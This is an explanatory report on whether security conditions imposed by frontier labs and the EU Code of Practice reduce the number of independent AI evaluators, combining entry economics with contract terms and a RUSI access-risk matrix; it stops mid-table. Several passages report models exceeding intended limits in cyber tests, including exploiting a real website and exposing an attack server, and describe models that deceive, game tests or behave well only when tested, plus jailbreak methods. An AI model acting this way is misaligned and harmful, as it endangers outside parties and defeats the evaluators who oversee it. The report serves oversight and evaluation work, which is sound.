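# Do security requirements shrink the pool of independent AI evaluators?

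## Independent AI evaluators and the security conditions they face

Independent AI evaluators are organisations and researchers who test AI models that other companies built or review those companies' safety practices. The best known of these companies, which people in the field call labs, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their main products are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

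An evaluator who wants to test a model before its release, or to look inside it, needs the lab's permission, and labs attach conditions, many of them about security. A lab may ask for proof that the evaluator protects its computers properly, check the backgrounds of the people involved, or insist that they work only on locked-down machines. The money and staff time needed to meet these conditions are the evaluator's security compliance cost. If that cost is high enough, it becomes a barrier to entry that keeps capable newcomers out and leaves the testing of frontier models to a few organisations.

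The pool is already small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier labs, wrote in its guide to third-party assessment that few organisations can do "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" work. It did not specify which of those qualities other organisations lack.

### What evaluators do and who they are

The most familiar kind of evaluation is the capability test, which measures what a model can do, especially what harm it could help someone do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods of the UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Its staff put large sets of questions to a model and grade the answers automatically, using a second model calibrated against human experts. They also give the model tools and have it search for a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Domain experts probe the model by hand.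 In the most expensive studies, the institute compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with older tools such as internet search. Automated tests take a few days, and the full programme can take several weeks.

Safeguard tests measure how well a lab's protections work. Testers try to get past the model's trained refusals and the filters around it, for instance by rephrasing a forbidden request or repeatedly pressing the model over a long conversation. Alignment assessments examine the model's own conduct: whether it deceives its users, games its tests or works against its developers' intentions. Evaluators also review lab practice by reading a lab's internal evidence and checking whether it supports the lab's conclusions about risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done several such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

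Besides METR, the non-profits include Transluce, which studies model behaviour, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. The firms include Irregular, a security company; Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models; and Accenture, a consultancy. The British institute has an American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Academics make up the rest. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the terms of outside evaluation. The signatories include professors at Berkeley, Princeton, Stanford, MIT and Oxford, and the heads of many small testing organisations. The list gives a rough idea of how many people with relevant skills work outside the labs, though signing the letter was not an offer to test anything.

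These groups differ widely in how much security they already have. The British institute built its systems with help from government information security experts. It pays for regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into its network. It divides its staff into groups with named members and differing access, and it gives each lab and each testing exercise its own code name. A new non-profit with five employees would have to build or buy its own version of all this.

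### Access levels and the cost of a leak

How much security a lab wants depends partly on how deeply the evaluator can inspect the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels.

An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning (chain of thought). This is enough to run a question set such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.

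Grey-box access gives an evaluator some access to a model's internals. The evaluator may see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses. Fine-tuning can test whether a model that refuses dangerous requests is still able to fulfil them. For example, a model that declines to discuss a pathogen may still have the knowledge, and a little further training can bring it out.

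White-box access covers all of a model's internals, including its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers can train a probe on activations to look for patterns associated with lying, which lets them check the model's honesty without relying on what it says.

Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence but puts more of the lab's secrets at risk. An evaluator who sees only next-word probabilities can work out details of a model's size and architecture that the lab keeps secret. Access to activations and gradients (the signals that guide training) makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the lab's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several labs may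 unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Security risk depends on more than the depth of access. Evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access because the tester sees only outputs, but a dishonest tester could use such a model to plan a cyberattack. A lab can also give white-box access without handing over the weights. It can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run approved operations through an interface, or invite them to its offices. On this view, deeper access requires stronger safeguards, but the evaluator need not be the one to provide them.

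Evaluators also need confidentiality, because a test loses its value once its questions leak into a model's training data. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore treat confidentiality as a duty that developers and evaluators owe each other. For the same reason, OpenAI has agreed in some external tests to keep no record of the evaluator's data.

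### Three kinds of security condition

With **organisational certification**, the lab relies on a third party's judgement of the evaluator's security as a whole. The usual document in the United States is a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm examines an organisation's security controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, so a newcomer cannot get one quickly even if it has the money. A lab's purchasing department might ask a small evaluator for a Type 2 report before giving it any access. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires an organisation to identify its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility for them and keep checking that they work.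 An accredited certifier audits the organisation and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly follow-up visits. Both documents cover general practices, such as promptly removing the accounts of people who leave, but do not certify that a particular test of a particular model is safe.

A lab may run background checks on the people who will see its systems, or reserve the right to refuse them. For example, under the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Governments run the strictest form of vetting, the security clearance, which authorizes a person or facility to handle classified information. Clearances matter to evaluators whose tests draw on classified material, such as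 information about nuclear weapons.

Infrastructure conditions govern where the work happens. They include test environments cut off from the internet, laptops centrally controlled by the lab or the evaluator's security staff, and logs of who opened which file. A mishap in an outside cybersecurity test of OpenAI models shows why labs care about these conditions. The models were told that they were offline and asked to break into a simulated target. The environment was connected to the internet by mistake, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model exploited the real website. No secrets leaked from the lab, but the exploit affected an outsider, so isolation also protects people other than the lab and the evaluator.

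The three kinds of condition differ in who can pay. Only the evaluator can obtain its own SOC 2 report, though a donor may cover the bill. The developer, however, can provide infrastructure. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI supplies the devices, workspace and computing power, so the evaluator's only expense is its staff's time.

### From short tests to embedded evaluators

Until recently, most outside testing was brief and came late. Charnock and colleagues report that the British institute and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, likewise concludes that Apollo, METR and CAISI lacked the time and model access for rigorous tests. OpenAI, however, had given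 some testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to chains of thought.

Giving evaluators more time helped less as models improved at recognising tests. A model that can deceive and can detect when it is being tested may behave well only during the test. Apollo Research (2026) concluded that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including white-box access. A related argument is that evaluators should also have access to the training process, since that is when a model would learn to deceive.

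On September 12, 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported a commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his essay, which Gyges (2026) quotes at length in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within a week, the signatories of a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed calls for embedding from Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and asked for access equal to that of a lab's own highly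 privileged employees. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that on September 22 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the lab to fix problems before publication.

Practice has been narrower, at least at OpenAI. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI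 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four choices but judged that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

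### A causal claim in two steps

The worry about security conditions is that they raise the cost of becoming an evaluator and so reduce the number of organisations that test frontier models.

Strict security requirements may not shrink the pool of evaluators. They may cost an evaluator little if the lab provides the laptops and the office. Even where certification is expensive, evaluators may not drop out if a foundation or a government pays for it. An organisation that does drop out may also have lacked the skills for the job. The Frontier Model Forum says that experts who can both draw out a model's full abilities and judge them in a field such as biology are scarce. That scarcity alone would keep the pool small.

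The main reason for doubt is that labs choose whom to admit. No certificate entitles its holder to test an unreleased model. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Gyges similarly argues that METR's authority inside Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. A lab can turn away an evaluator whose methods it dislikes, however good the evaluator's security is. It can also lend an evaluator it badly wants everything that evaluator lacks. Labs also weigh things other than security. Anthropic's list of what evaluators need includes expertise and independence, and Anthropic further reduces the number of candidates by ruling out evaluators who hold equity in the company.

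A short list of evaluators is by itself weak evidence that expensive security requirements shrink the pool, because selective labs and scarce expertise would also produce a short list. Stronger evidence would be an evaluator that a lab wanted to use but that failed to meet its security requirements, or one that gained access only after paying to meet them. Without such cases, one can look at industries where a regulator raised the cost of entry on a known date and compare the number of firms before and after.

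## Economic theory: fixed compliance costs and the number of evaluators

Economic theory gives a reason to expect security requirements to reduce the number of evaluators. A firm enters a market if it expects to earn enough to cover its fixed costs, which stay the same however much work it does. Each new firm takes customers from the others and pushes prices down, until the next firm would lose money by entering. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) shows that, in a wide range of models of competition, earnings per firm fall as the number of firms rises. Much security spending is a fixed cost. An evaluator that tests twenty models a year needs the same SOC 2 report as one that tests a single model, but can spread the cost over twenty jobs.

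Other models predict that a security standard could bring evaluators in, or make no difference to their number.

### Salop's circular market

Salop (1979), in *Monopolistic Competition With Outside Goods*, imagined customers spread evenly around a circle and firms spaced equally along it. Customers lose something by buying from a distant firm. Barro (2024) explains in *Markups and Entry in a Circular Hotelling Model* that distance is a metaphor for anything that makes a customer prefer one seller to another at the same price. For evaluators, distance can stand for speciality, since a lab that wants a test of biological risk gets less from a team that mostly tests hacking skills.

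The model needs six symbols:

- L is the number of evaluations that labs buy in a year.
- N is the number of evaluators.
- F is each evaluator's fixed cost per year, including security.
- c is the extra cost of doing one more evaluation.
- p is the price of an evaluation.
- t is the mismatch cost: what a lab would lose if the job and the evaluator's speciality were a full circle apart. The circle has a circumference of 1, so at distance x the loss is tx.

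Suppose one evaluator charges p and all its rivals charge r. The nearest rival on each side is 1/N away. A job at distance x costs the lab p + tx if the evaluator does it and r + t(1/N − x) if the rival does. These costs are equal at x = 1/(2N) + (r − p)/(2t). The evaluator wins every job closer than that on both sides, so it does L × [1/N + (r − p)/t] jobs.

If it raises its price by a dollar, it earns a dollar more on each job it keeps but loses L/t jobs, each of which would have brought in p − c. At the best price the gain and the loss cancel out. When all evaluators charge the same, each does L/N jobs, so L/N = (p − c) × L/t, and the price is p = c + t/N. Each evaluator earns t/N on each of its L/N jobs, or Lt/N² in all, before fixed costs. Newcomers keep arriving while Lt/N² is greater than F. Entry stops when the two are equal, which gives

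N = √(Lt/F).

In an example with invented numbers, labs buy 100 evaluations a year (L = 100), the mismatch cost t is $400,000, and each evaluator has fixed costs F of $400,000 a year. Then N = √100 = 10. Each evaluator does ten jobs a year, charges $40,000 above the cost of each job, and just covers its fixed costs. If fixed costs rise fourfold, to $1.6 million, N falls to √25 = 5. The five remaining evaluators do twenty jobs each and charge $80,000 above cost. Labs also get a worse fit, because the greatest distance between a job and its nearest evaluator doubles.

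A fourfold rise in fixed costs always halves the number of firms in this model. Barro finds the same square-root rule in a version where customers buy less as prices rise. The size of the drop depends on the model, however. Polo also gives a formula for firms that sell identical products and choose how much to produce, under which the same rise would take a market from ten firms to four.

### How far the model fits evaluators

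Security is only part of an evaluator's fixed costs, so a fourfold rise in security costs has a smaller effect than a fourfold rise in F. If security makes up half of the $400,000 and then quadruples, F rises to $1 million and the market supports six evaluators. If it makes up a tenth, F rises to $520,000 and eight remain. Published certification prices matter because they help to show how much of an evaluator's budget goes to security.

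The number of firms must also be a whole number, which matters most when there are few of them. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with a market of two firms, where a small fall in the cost of entry does not change the number of firms unless it makes the cost low enough for a third to enter. In the example above, two evaluators could each earn $10 million before fixed costs, but three could earn only about $4.4 million each. Fixed costs could fall from $10 million by more than half before a third evaluator entered. A modest subsidy might therefore appear to fail even if cost was the obstacle.

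Growth in demand can also hide the effect of higher fixed costs. If demand L and fixed costs F both rise fourfold, the number of firms N stays the same. In Barro's version, N rises only with the square root of the number of jobs of familiar kinds, but it rises in proportion to the length of the circle, which here would grow as new kinds of test are added. Growth can even reduce the number of firms. Gu and Wenzel (2026), in *Product differentiation, economies of scale and entry*, add unit costs that fall as a firm does more work. Beyond a certain market size, firms in their model compete so hard for volume that a larger market supports fewer of them.

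Many evaluators are non-profits funded partly by donors. The model can account for this by treating a yearly grant as a cut in F. Its assumption that anyone who pays F may compete for the work fits less well, since no lab has to give an evaluator access. Barro also notes that the model describes a long-run outcome and leaves out the dynamics of entry and exit. The market for evaluating frontier models is only a few years old and may be far from that outcome.

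In this theory, having fewer firms is not always a loss. Free entry in Salop's model produces twice as many firms as would be efficient, because a newcomer earns much of its income by taking jobs from others while adding another set of fixed costs. With fixed costs of $400,000, five evaluators would be better than ten. Gu and Wenzel find even more excess entry when larger firms have lower unit costs. But the calculation leaves out the value of a second opinion. Two evaluators who test the same AI model may disagree, and the disagreement gives the public information that neither the lab nor the evaluators paid for. This is a good reason to want more evaluators than the number that is efficient in Salop's model.

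### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger that adds more than 100 points there is presumed illegal. The Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines that contain these thresholds, according to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025).

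Ten equal evaluators each have 10% of the market, so the index is 10 × 10² = 1,000. With five, each has 20%, and the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. The fourfold rise in fixed costs would therefore take the market from well below the threshold to above it. The thresholds give a sense of scale, but they are for mergers, and no law applies them to a market that shrinks because entry costs rise.

A simple count of evaluators can mislead because it ignores how the work is divided. If one of ten evaluators does half the work and the other nine share the rest equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 2,780, compared with 2,000 for five equal firms. The Department of Justice allows a count of significant competitors where shares are hard to measure. Such a count is likely to be necessary for evaluators, because their work is hard to compare, ranging from an afternoon of prompts to months inside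 a lab.

### Separate requirements or one shared standard

Labs may set different security requirements. Suppose four labs each buy 25 of the 100 evaluations. An evaluator spends $200,000 a year on fixed costs other than security, and meeting each set of security requirements costs another $200,000.

An evaluator that wants to work for all four labs pays for security once if the labs share a standard, but four times if their requirements are incompatible.

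| Invented case | Fixed cost per evaluator | Evaluators | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared standard | $400,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Four incompatible sets of requirements | $1,000,000 | 6 | 1,667 |
| Fourfold rise in all fixed costs | $1,600,000 | 5 | 2,000 |

An evaluator could try to save money by working for only one lab. Its fixed costs would be $400,000, but even if it replaced one of the six competitors, it would earn only about $278,000 to cover them. The six larger evaluators spread their other fixed costs over four labs, so they need to earn less from each. Incompatible requirements therefore burden small specialists most.

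A shared standard could also raise costs for some evaluators. If the strictest lab sets the level, an evaluator that works only for the most lenient lab will pay more than before. If the standard in this example cost more than $800,000, even evaluators that work for all four labs would pay more than under separate rules.

### How a standard can bring evaluators in

The analysis so far has treated security only as a cost, but labs have a reason to ask for it because they cannot easily see how careful an evaluator is. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes what can happen when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Buyers pay a price that reflects average quality, the best sellers leave because that price is too low, and average quality falls, which lowers the price further.

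Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, asked whether a minimum quality standard could help. In his model, as described by the blog Healthcare Economist, sellers differ in quality, and better ones could earn more elsewhere. In equilibrium, the best remaining seller could earn exactly the market price in other work. That price depends on the sellers' average quality and their number. If quality starts at zero and the best remaining seller has quality q, the average is q/2. A minimum of M raises the average to (q + M)/2, but removes everyone below M.

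A simplified version shows how a minimum standard can increase the number of sellers. Suppose 100 organisations could test models, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. An organisation of quality q could earn q thousand dollars doing something else. Labs pay each evaluator $1,500 per point of average quality, however many evaluators there are. If everyone joins, the average is 50 and the price is $75,000, so organisations above 75 leave. The average then falls to 37.5 and the price to about $56,000, so more organisations leave, and this continues until none are left. With a minimum quality of 30, the market settles with the 60 organisations between 30 and 90, whose average quality is 60 and who are paid $90,000 each. With a minimum of 60, all 40 organisations that qualify stay, which is fewer than with a minimum of 30 but more than with no minimum.

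According to Healthcare Economist, standards help most when buyers care a lot about quality, when demand responds little to price and when quality is cheap to provide. Labs clearly care about leaks, but security will cost a new non-profit more than a consultancy that already has a security department. Leland's model also implies that *some* minimum standard always improves welfare when buyers cannot judge quality at all. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, rejects this as a general result because it does not hold if sellers' opportunity costs fall as quality rises. Leland assumed that they rise.

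Leland's argument also applies only to the quality that the standard measures. A lab can use a SOC 2 report to judge an evaluator's computer security, but not the quality of its tests. If the best testers have weak security, a minimum security standard will make the average evaluation worse.

A security certificate can help a new evaluator even if nobody requires it. Labs know how evaluators they have worked with for years handle secrets, but a new group has no such record. A certificate can make up for this if careful organisations find it easier to get than careless ones do. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to reveal, and that a planner could improve efficiency by raising the standard. But price also affects who gets certified, so a careful group of five may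 go without a certificate because it cannot afford one.

### Who would gain from strict requirements

Some firms profit from high costs as long as their competitors bear more of them. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a dominant firm with many small competitors. Raising their costs benefits the firm immediately, because they produce less and the market price rises, whereas it would lose money by cutting prices to drive them out. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the firm can charge for its existing output by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

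That mechanism relies on costs that grow with output. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the early theory focused on such costs. A fixed cost such as a yearly audit gives a rival that stays in the market no reason to change its prices, so the dominant firm gains only when some rivals leave or never enter.

The gain could still be large. If one of the ten evaluators in the earlier example already has all the security that a new rule requires, its fixed costs stay at $400,000 while everyone else's rise to $1.6 million. Five evaluators remain, and each earns $1.6 million before fixed costs. The prepared evaluator, which used to break even, now makes $1.2 million a year. A large consultancy or an evaluator with long-standing government contracts might be in this position. The profit would give such an evaluator a motive to lobby for rules it already meets, but it doesn't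 show that any evaluator has done so.

Labs have mixed interests in how many evaluators there are. As customers, they pay more and have less choice when there are few. But a lab may not want the most thorough test available, and fewer evaluators mean fewer people who could leak its secrets and fewer critical reports before a launch. Demanding security requirements also give a lab a respectable reason to turn evaluators away, though it needs one only where an open refusal would be embarrassing.

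A large lab might also gain at the expense of smaller labs. Salop and Scheffman's framework covers firms that bid up the price of something their rivals need. If a law required outside testing before release, a shortage of approved evaluators would delay small labs most, because large labs could book the available evaluators in advance.

### Why the market could stay small at zero cost

In the circular market, very low fixed costs would bring in a very large number of firms, but labs would not admit them all. Suppose each of the four labs has room for three evaluators. If they all choose different ones, twelve evaluators have work, and with equal shares the HHI is 833. If they all choose the same three, the HHI is 3,333, and neither figure depends on security costs.

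Labs have ordinary reasons to use only a few evaluators. Each additional one takes up staff time and adds some risk of a leak, while the tenth evaluation of a model probably reveals less than the second. If each evaluator has a 2% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three evaluators and 18% with ten. If better security cut each evaluator's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one leak with ten evaluators would be about 5%, lower than with three before. A lab that limits the number of evaluators for fear of leaks might therefore admit more under stricter requirements.

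Having few customers also makes it risky to invest in security. An evaluator that spends $200,000 to satisfy one lab cannot get the money back if the lab loses interest. Once the evaluator has paid, the lab can offer a lower fee or less access than it first suggested. Economists call this the hold-up problem. An evaluator that expects this may decide not to spend the money, even if the original terms would have covered the cost.

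Competition over quality can have a similar effect. Lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business describe a "natural oligopoly", in which customers agree on which product is best and differ only in how much they will pay for quality. If the keenest customer values quality between two and four times as much as the least keen, only the two best firms make a profit, however many could enter. Frontier labs are rich and want much the same expertise, so they may all hire the same few teams.

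### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations differ in what should happen when requirements change or when somebody else pays for them.

| Explanation | If requirements become stricter | If a donor or lab pays the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs keep evaluators out | Small evaluators leave first | New evaluators enter |
| A standard builds trust | Labs admit more evaluators they have never worked with | More newcomers get certificates, and labs admit them |
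| Large evaluators raise rivals' costs | Those that lobbied for the rules gain work | New evaluators enter and the large ones lose work |
| Labs limit the number of places | Little change, or more places if leaks were the worry | Little change |
| Labs all want the same top teams | Little change | Little change |

The size of the evaluators that leave can help show whether fixed costs drove them out, because these costs weigh most on evaluators with few jobs. Researchers have used this pattern to study audit firms that left the market after regulation tightened. Prices are less reliable evidence, because although fixed costs raise them in the standard case, Salop found that higher costs can lower prices in the long run when firms' territories only just touch.

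Records of unsuccessful applications would help more. If labs regularly rejected evaluators that had every certificate, the labs' choices or the evaluators' skills would be limiting the pool. Separating those two explanations would require a rule that obliged labs to admit anyone who met a published standard. Many new evaluators would then find work if labs had been rationing places, but few would if labs had already been using every team good enough to hire.

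## Rules, contracts and expert consultations: what evaluators are asked to have

How much security costs reduce the number of evaluators depends on what labs and governments demand. The European Union has written a test for outside evaluators, and Transluce has published the terms of its contract with OpenAI. Experts have proposed much more. Little of this binds anyone except the parties to one contract and the signatories of one voluntary code, and much of the wording lets the lab decide how much security is enough.

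### The European test for an outside evaluator

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are among the most advanced on the market, because such models could do harm on a large scale. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. A lab that signs it agrees to have independent outside evaluators test its models, in addition to running its own tests. To qualify, an evaluator must:

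- have significant expertise in the risk concerned, along with skill and experience in testing models;
- have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place";
- agree to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs to see any.

The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The test for evaluators does not specify a certificate, a level of protection or how an evaluator should prove its security. A lab may rely on an evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff, but there is no such provision for security. A cautious lab may therefore ask for a certificate, because that is easier to defend than its own judgement of an unfamiliar evaluator's network.

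Summaries of the rule can make it sound tougher than it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight labs' practices, says evaluators must follow "strict" security and confidentiality protocols. A five-person group with encrypted laptops and good security habits might have appropriate security for a test that involves only prompts, but would have trouble meeting a strict standard.

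The lab is responsible for much of the security work. When it gives evaluators deeper access, it must consider the risks to the model and take suitable precautions. It must also run background checks on employees and contractors who might obtain access to unreleased weights, and the rules on outside evaluation do not remove that duty. The duty would not normally cover an evaluator who only sends prompts.

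Labs must also keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and encrypt the copies. Their security must account for several kinds of attacker, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Few small non-profits could protect weights in their own offices against such a group, so labs have good reason to host white-box tests themselves.

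The Code also limits who can pay for an evaluator's security. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the lab. Borrowing the lab's laptops for one project seems compatible with that, but an evaluator that relied on one lab's money to maintain its security programme might no longer count as independent. Foundations and governments could pay without compromising the evaluator's independence from the lab. Small labs that sign the Code may ask the EU's AI Office for support, but small evaluators have no equivalent.

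The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the same text, sets different rules for the period after a model's release. Labs must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the released model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an online interface, on their premises or on hardware they supply. They must also publish their criteria for judging applications. The criteria and the security measures may vary with the kind of access.

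Published criteria let a new evaluator see what a lab wants before spending any money. They also offer some protection against the hold-up problem, since a lab would find it harder to raise its demands once an evaluator had paid to meet them. But each lab writes its own criteria, so different labs' requirements could still be incompatible.

The Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's enforcement powers, including demanding information and recalling models, were to begin on August 2, 2026. The Code's duties fall on labs, so an evaluator with poor security breaks no rule, but a lab that has signed the Code can't count that evaluator's work towards the required outside evaluation.

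### When a lab finds no qualified evaluator

A signatory to the Code may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as another whose risks it has good reason to consider acceptable. The second is when it looked early for evaluators, promptly notified those it identified, and still could not appoint a qualified one. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the signatory must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it may still release the model.

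Combined with a demanding security requirement, this exception could reduce outside testing. Suppose a lab publishes a call for evaluators who can test whether its model manipulates people, and asks applicants for a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Such a report covers months of work, so a research group that first learns of the requirement from the call cannot have one four weeks later. If no applicant already has a report, the lab can say it searched and found nobody.

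This would be a strained use of the text. Security has to be "necessary" to count as appropriate, and a lab that could host the test on its own machines would struggle to explain why the evaluator's office network needed an audit. A lab that uses the exception must also widen its safety margin to allow for uncertainty, justify its decision to the AI Office before release, and be ready for questions from the Commission. It would find it hard to claim that no qualified evaluator exists while METR, Apollo Research and others are already working inside labs.

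The claim would be easier to make for some risks than for others, because the Code requires expertise in the particular risk. It names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A specialist in hacking may have excellent security but know nothing about manipulation, while the people who do may be psychologists at a university with no security certificate.

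However, a lab can avoid newcomers without using the exception. The Code sets no minimum number of evaluators before release, so a lab can meet its duty by hiring established organisations that already satisfy its security staff. A strict reading of the security test is therefore more likely to concentrate the work in those organisations than to stop it.

The European technology policy think tank interface called mandatory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting. It wanted labs to qualify for an exemption only after a four-week search for evaluators, partly to help new evaluators enter the market, and it favoured a system of accreditation. The final text mentions a four-week search only as an example of what a lab might do.

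The Code may also support more evaluators by creating work for them. By the square-root rule in Salop's model, a market of ten evaluators would shrink to eight if the security test raised fixed costs by half and nothing else changed. If the Code also doubled the number of evaluations labs buy, the market would grow to eleven. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. But they warned that the Act's training-compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

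### What OpenAI's contracts ask for

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is more specific than the Code. As described earlier, OpenAI approves and screens the staff and supplies the devices. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The terms Transluce lists do not include a security certificate.

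OpenAI announced common protocols for its four embedded assessors, including a secure environment at OpenAI's own site, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods. Embedding spares an evaluator much of its security spending but requires more staff time. The pilot will take 24 months of Apollo Research's staff time. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, so it must fund its salaries from other sources. But salary costs, unlike the cost of a certificate, rise with each project, so embedding should favour large evaluators less than certification does, at least while the projects are short.

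Longer projects may be harder for small groups. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Charnock and several co-authors published in September 2026, argues that embedding can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls. It also recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least quarterly, which a group of five could not do at several labs at once.

None of these terms is a legal requirement for evaluators in general. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under a "White House Accord", but he writes that nobody was forcing the company to do it. Another lab could set different terms, and OpenAI could change its own.

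Conditions for evaluators who run tests on their own systems will probably become stricter. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills on simulated networks, with live internet access so the models could download tools. OpenAI reported 19 events in which models from two labs went beyond the intended limits, including two involving its own GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, though the setup did not work. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

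An evaluator without such monitoring might have found out much later, perhaps from a victim. After this case and the similar one at Irregular, OpenAI announced a review of what it expects from outside testers, covering isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, when to stop a test and whom to notify. Anthropic published practices for cyber evaluators the same month. Round-the-clock security monitoring is a heavy fixed cost for a small evaluator, but it also protects outsiders, so the expense alone is not enough reason to drop it.

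### The RUSI taskforce

The fullest list of proposed conditions is in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The paper draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. The 39 people who took part across both included engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier labs. Google supported the project but may not share the authors' views.

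The taskforce produced a matrix that sets kinds of access against kinds of risk. A rating of "high" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means that the access helps considerably but is not the main route, and "low" that it contributes little. Some of the ratings are:

| Evaluator's access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
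|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |

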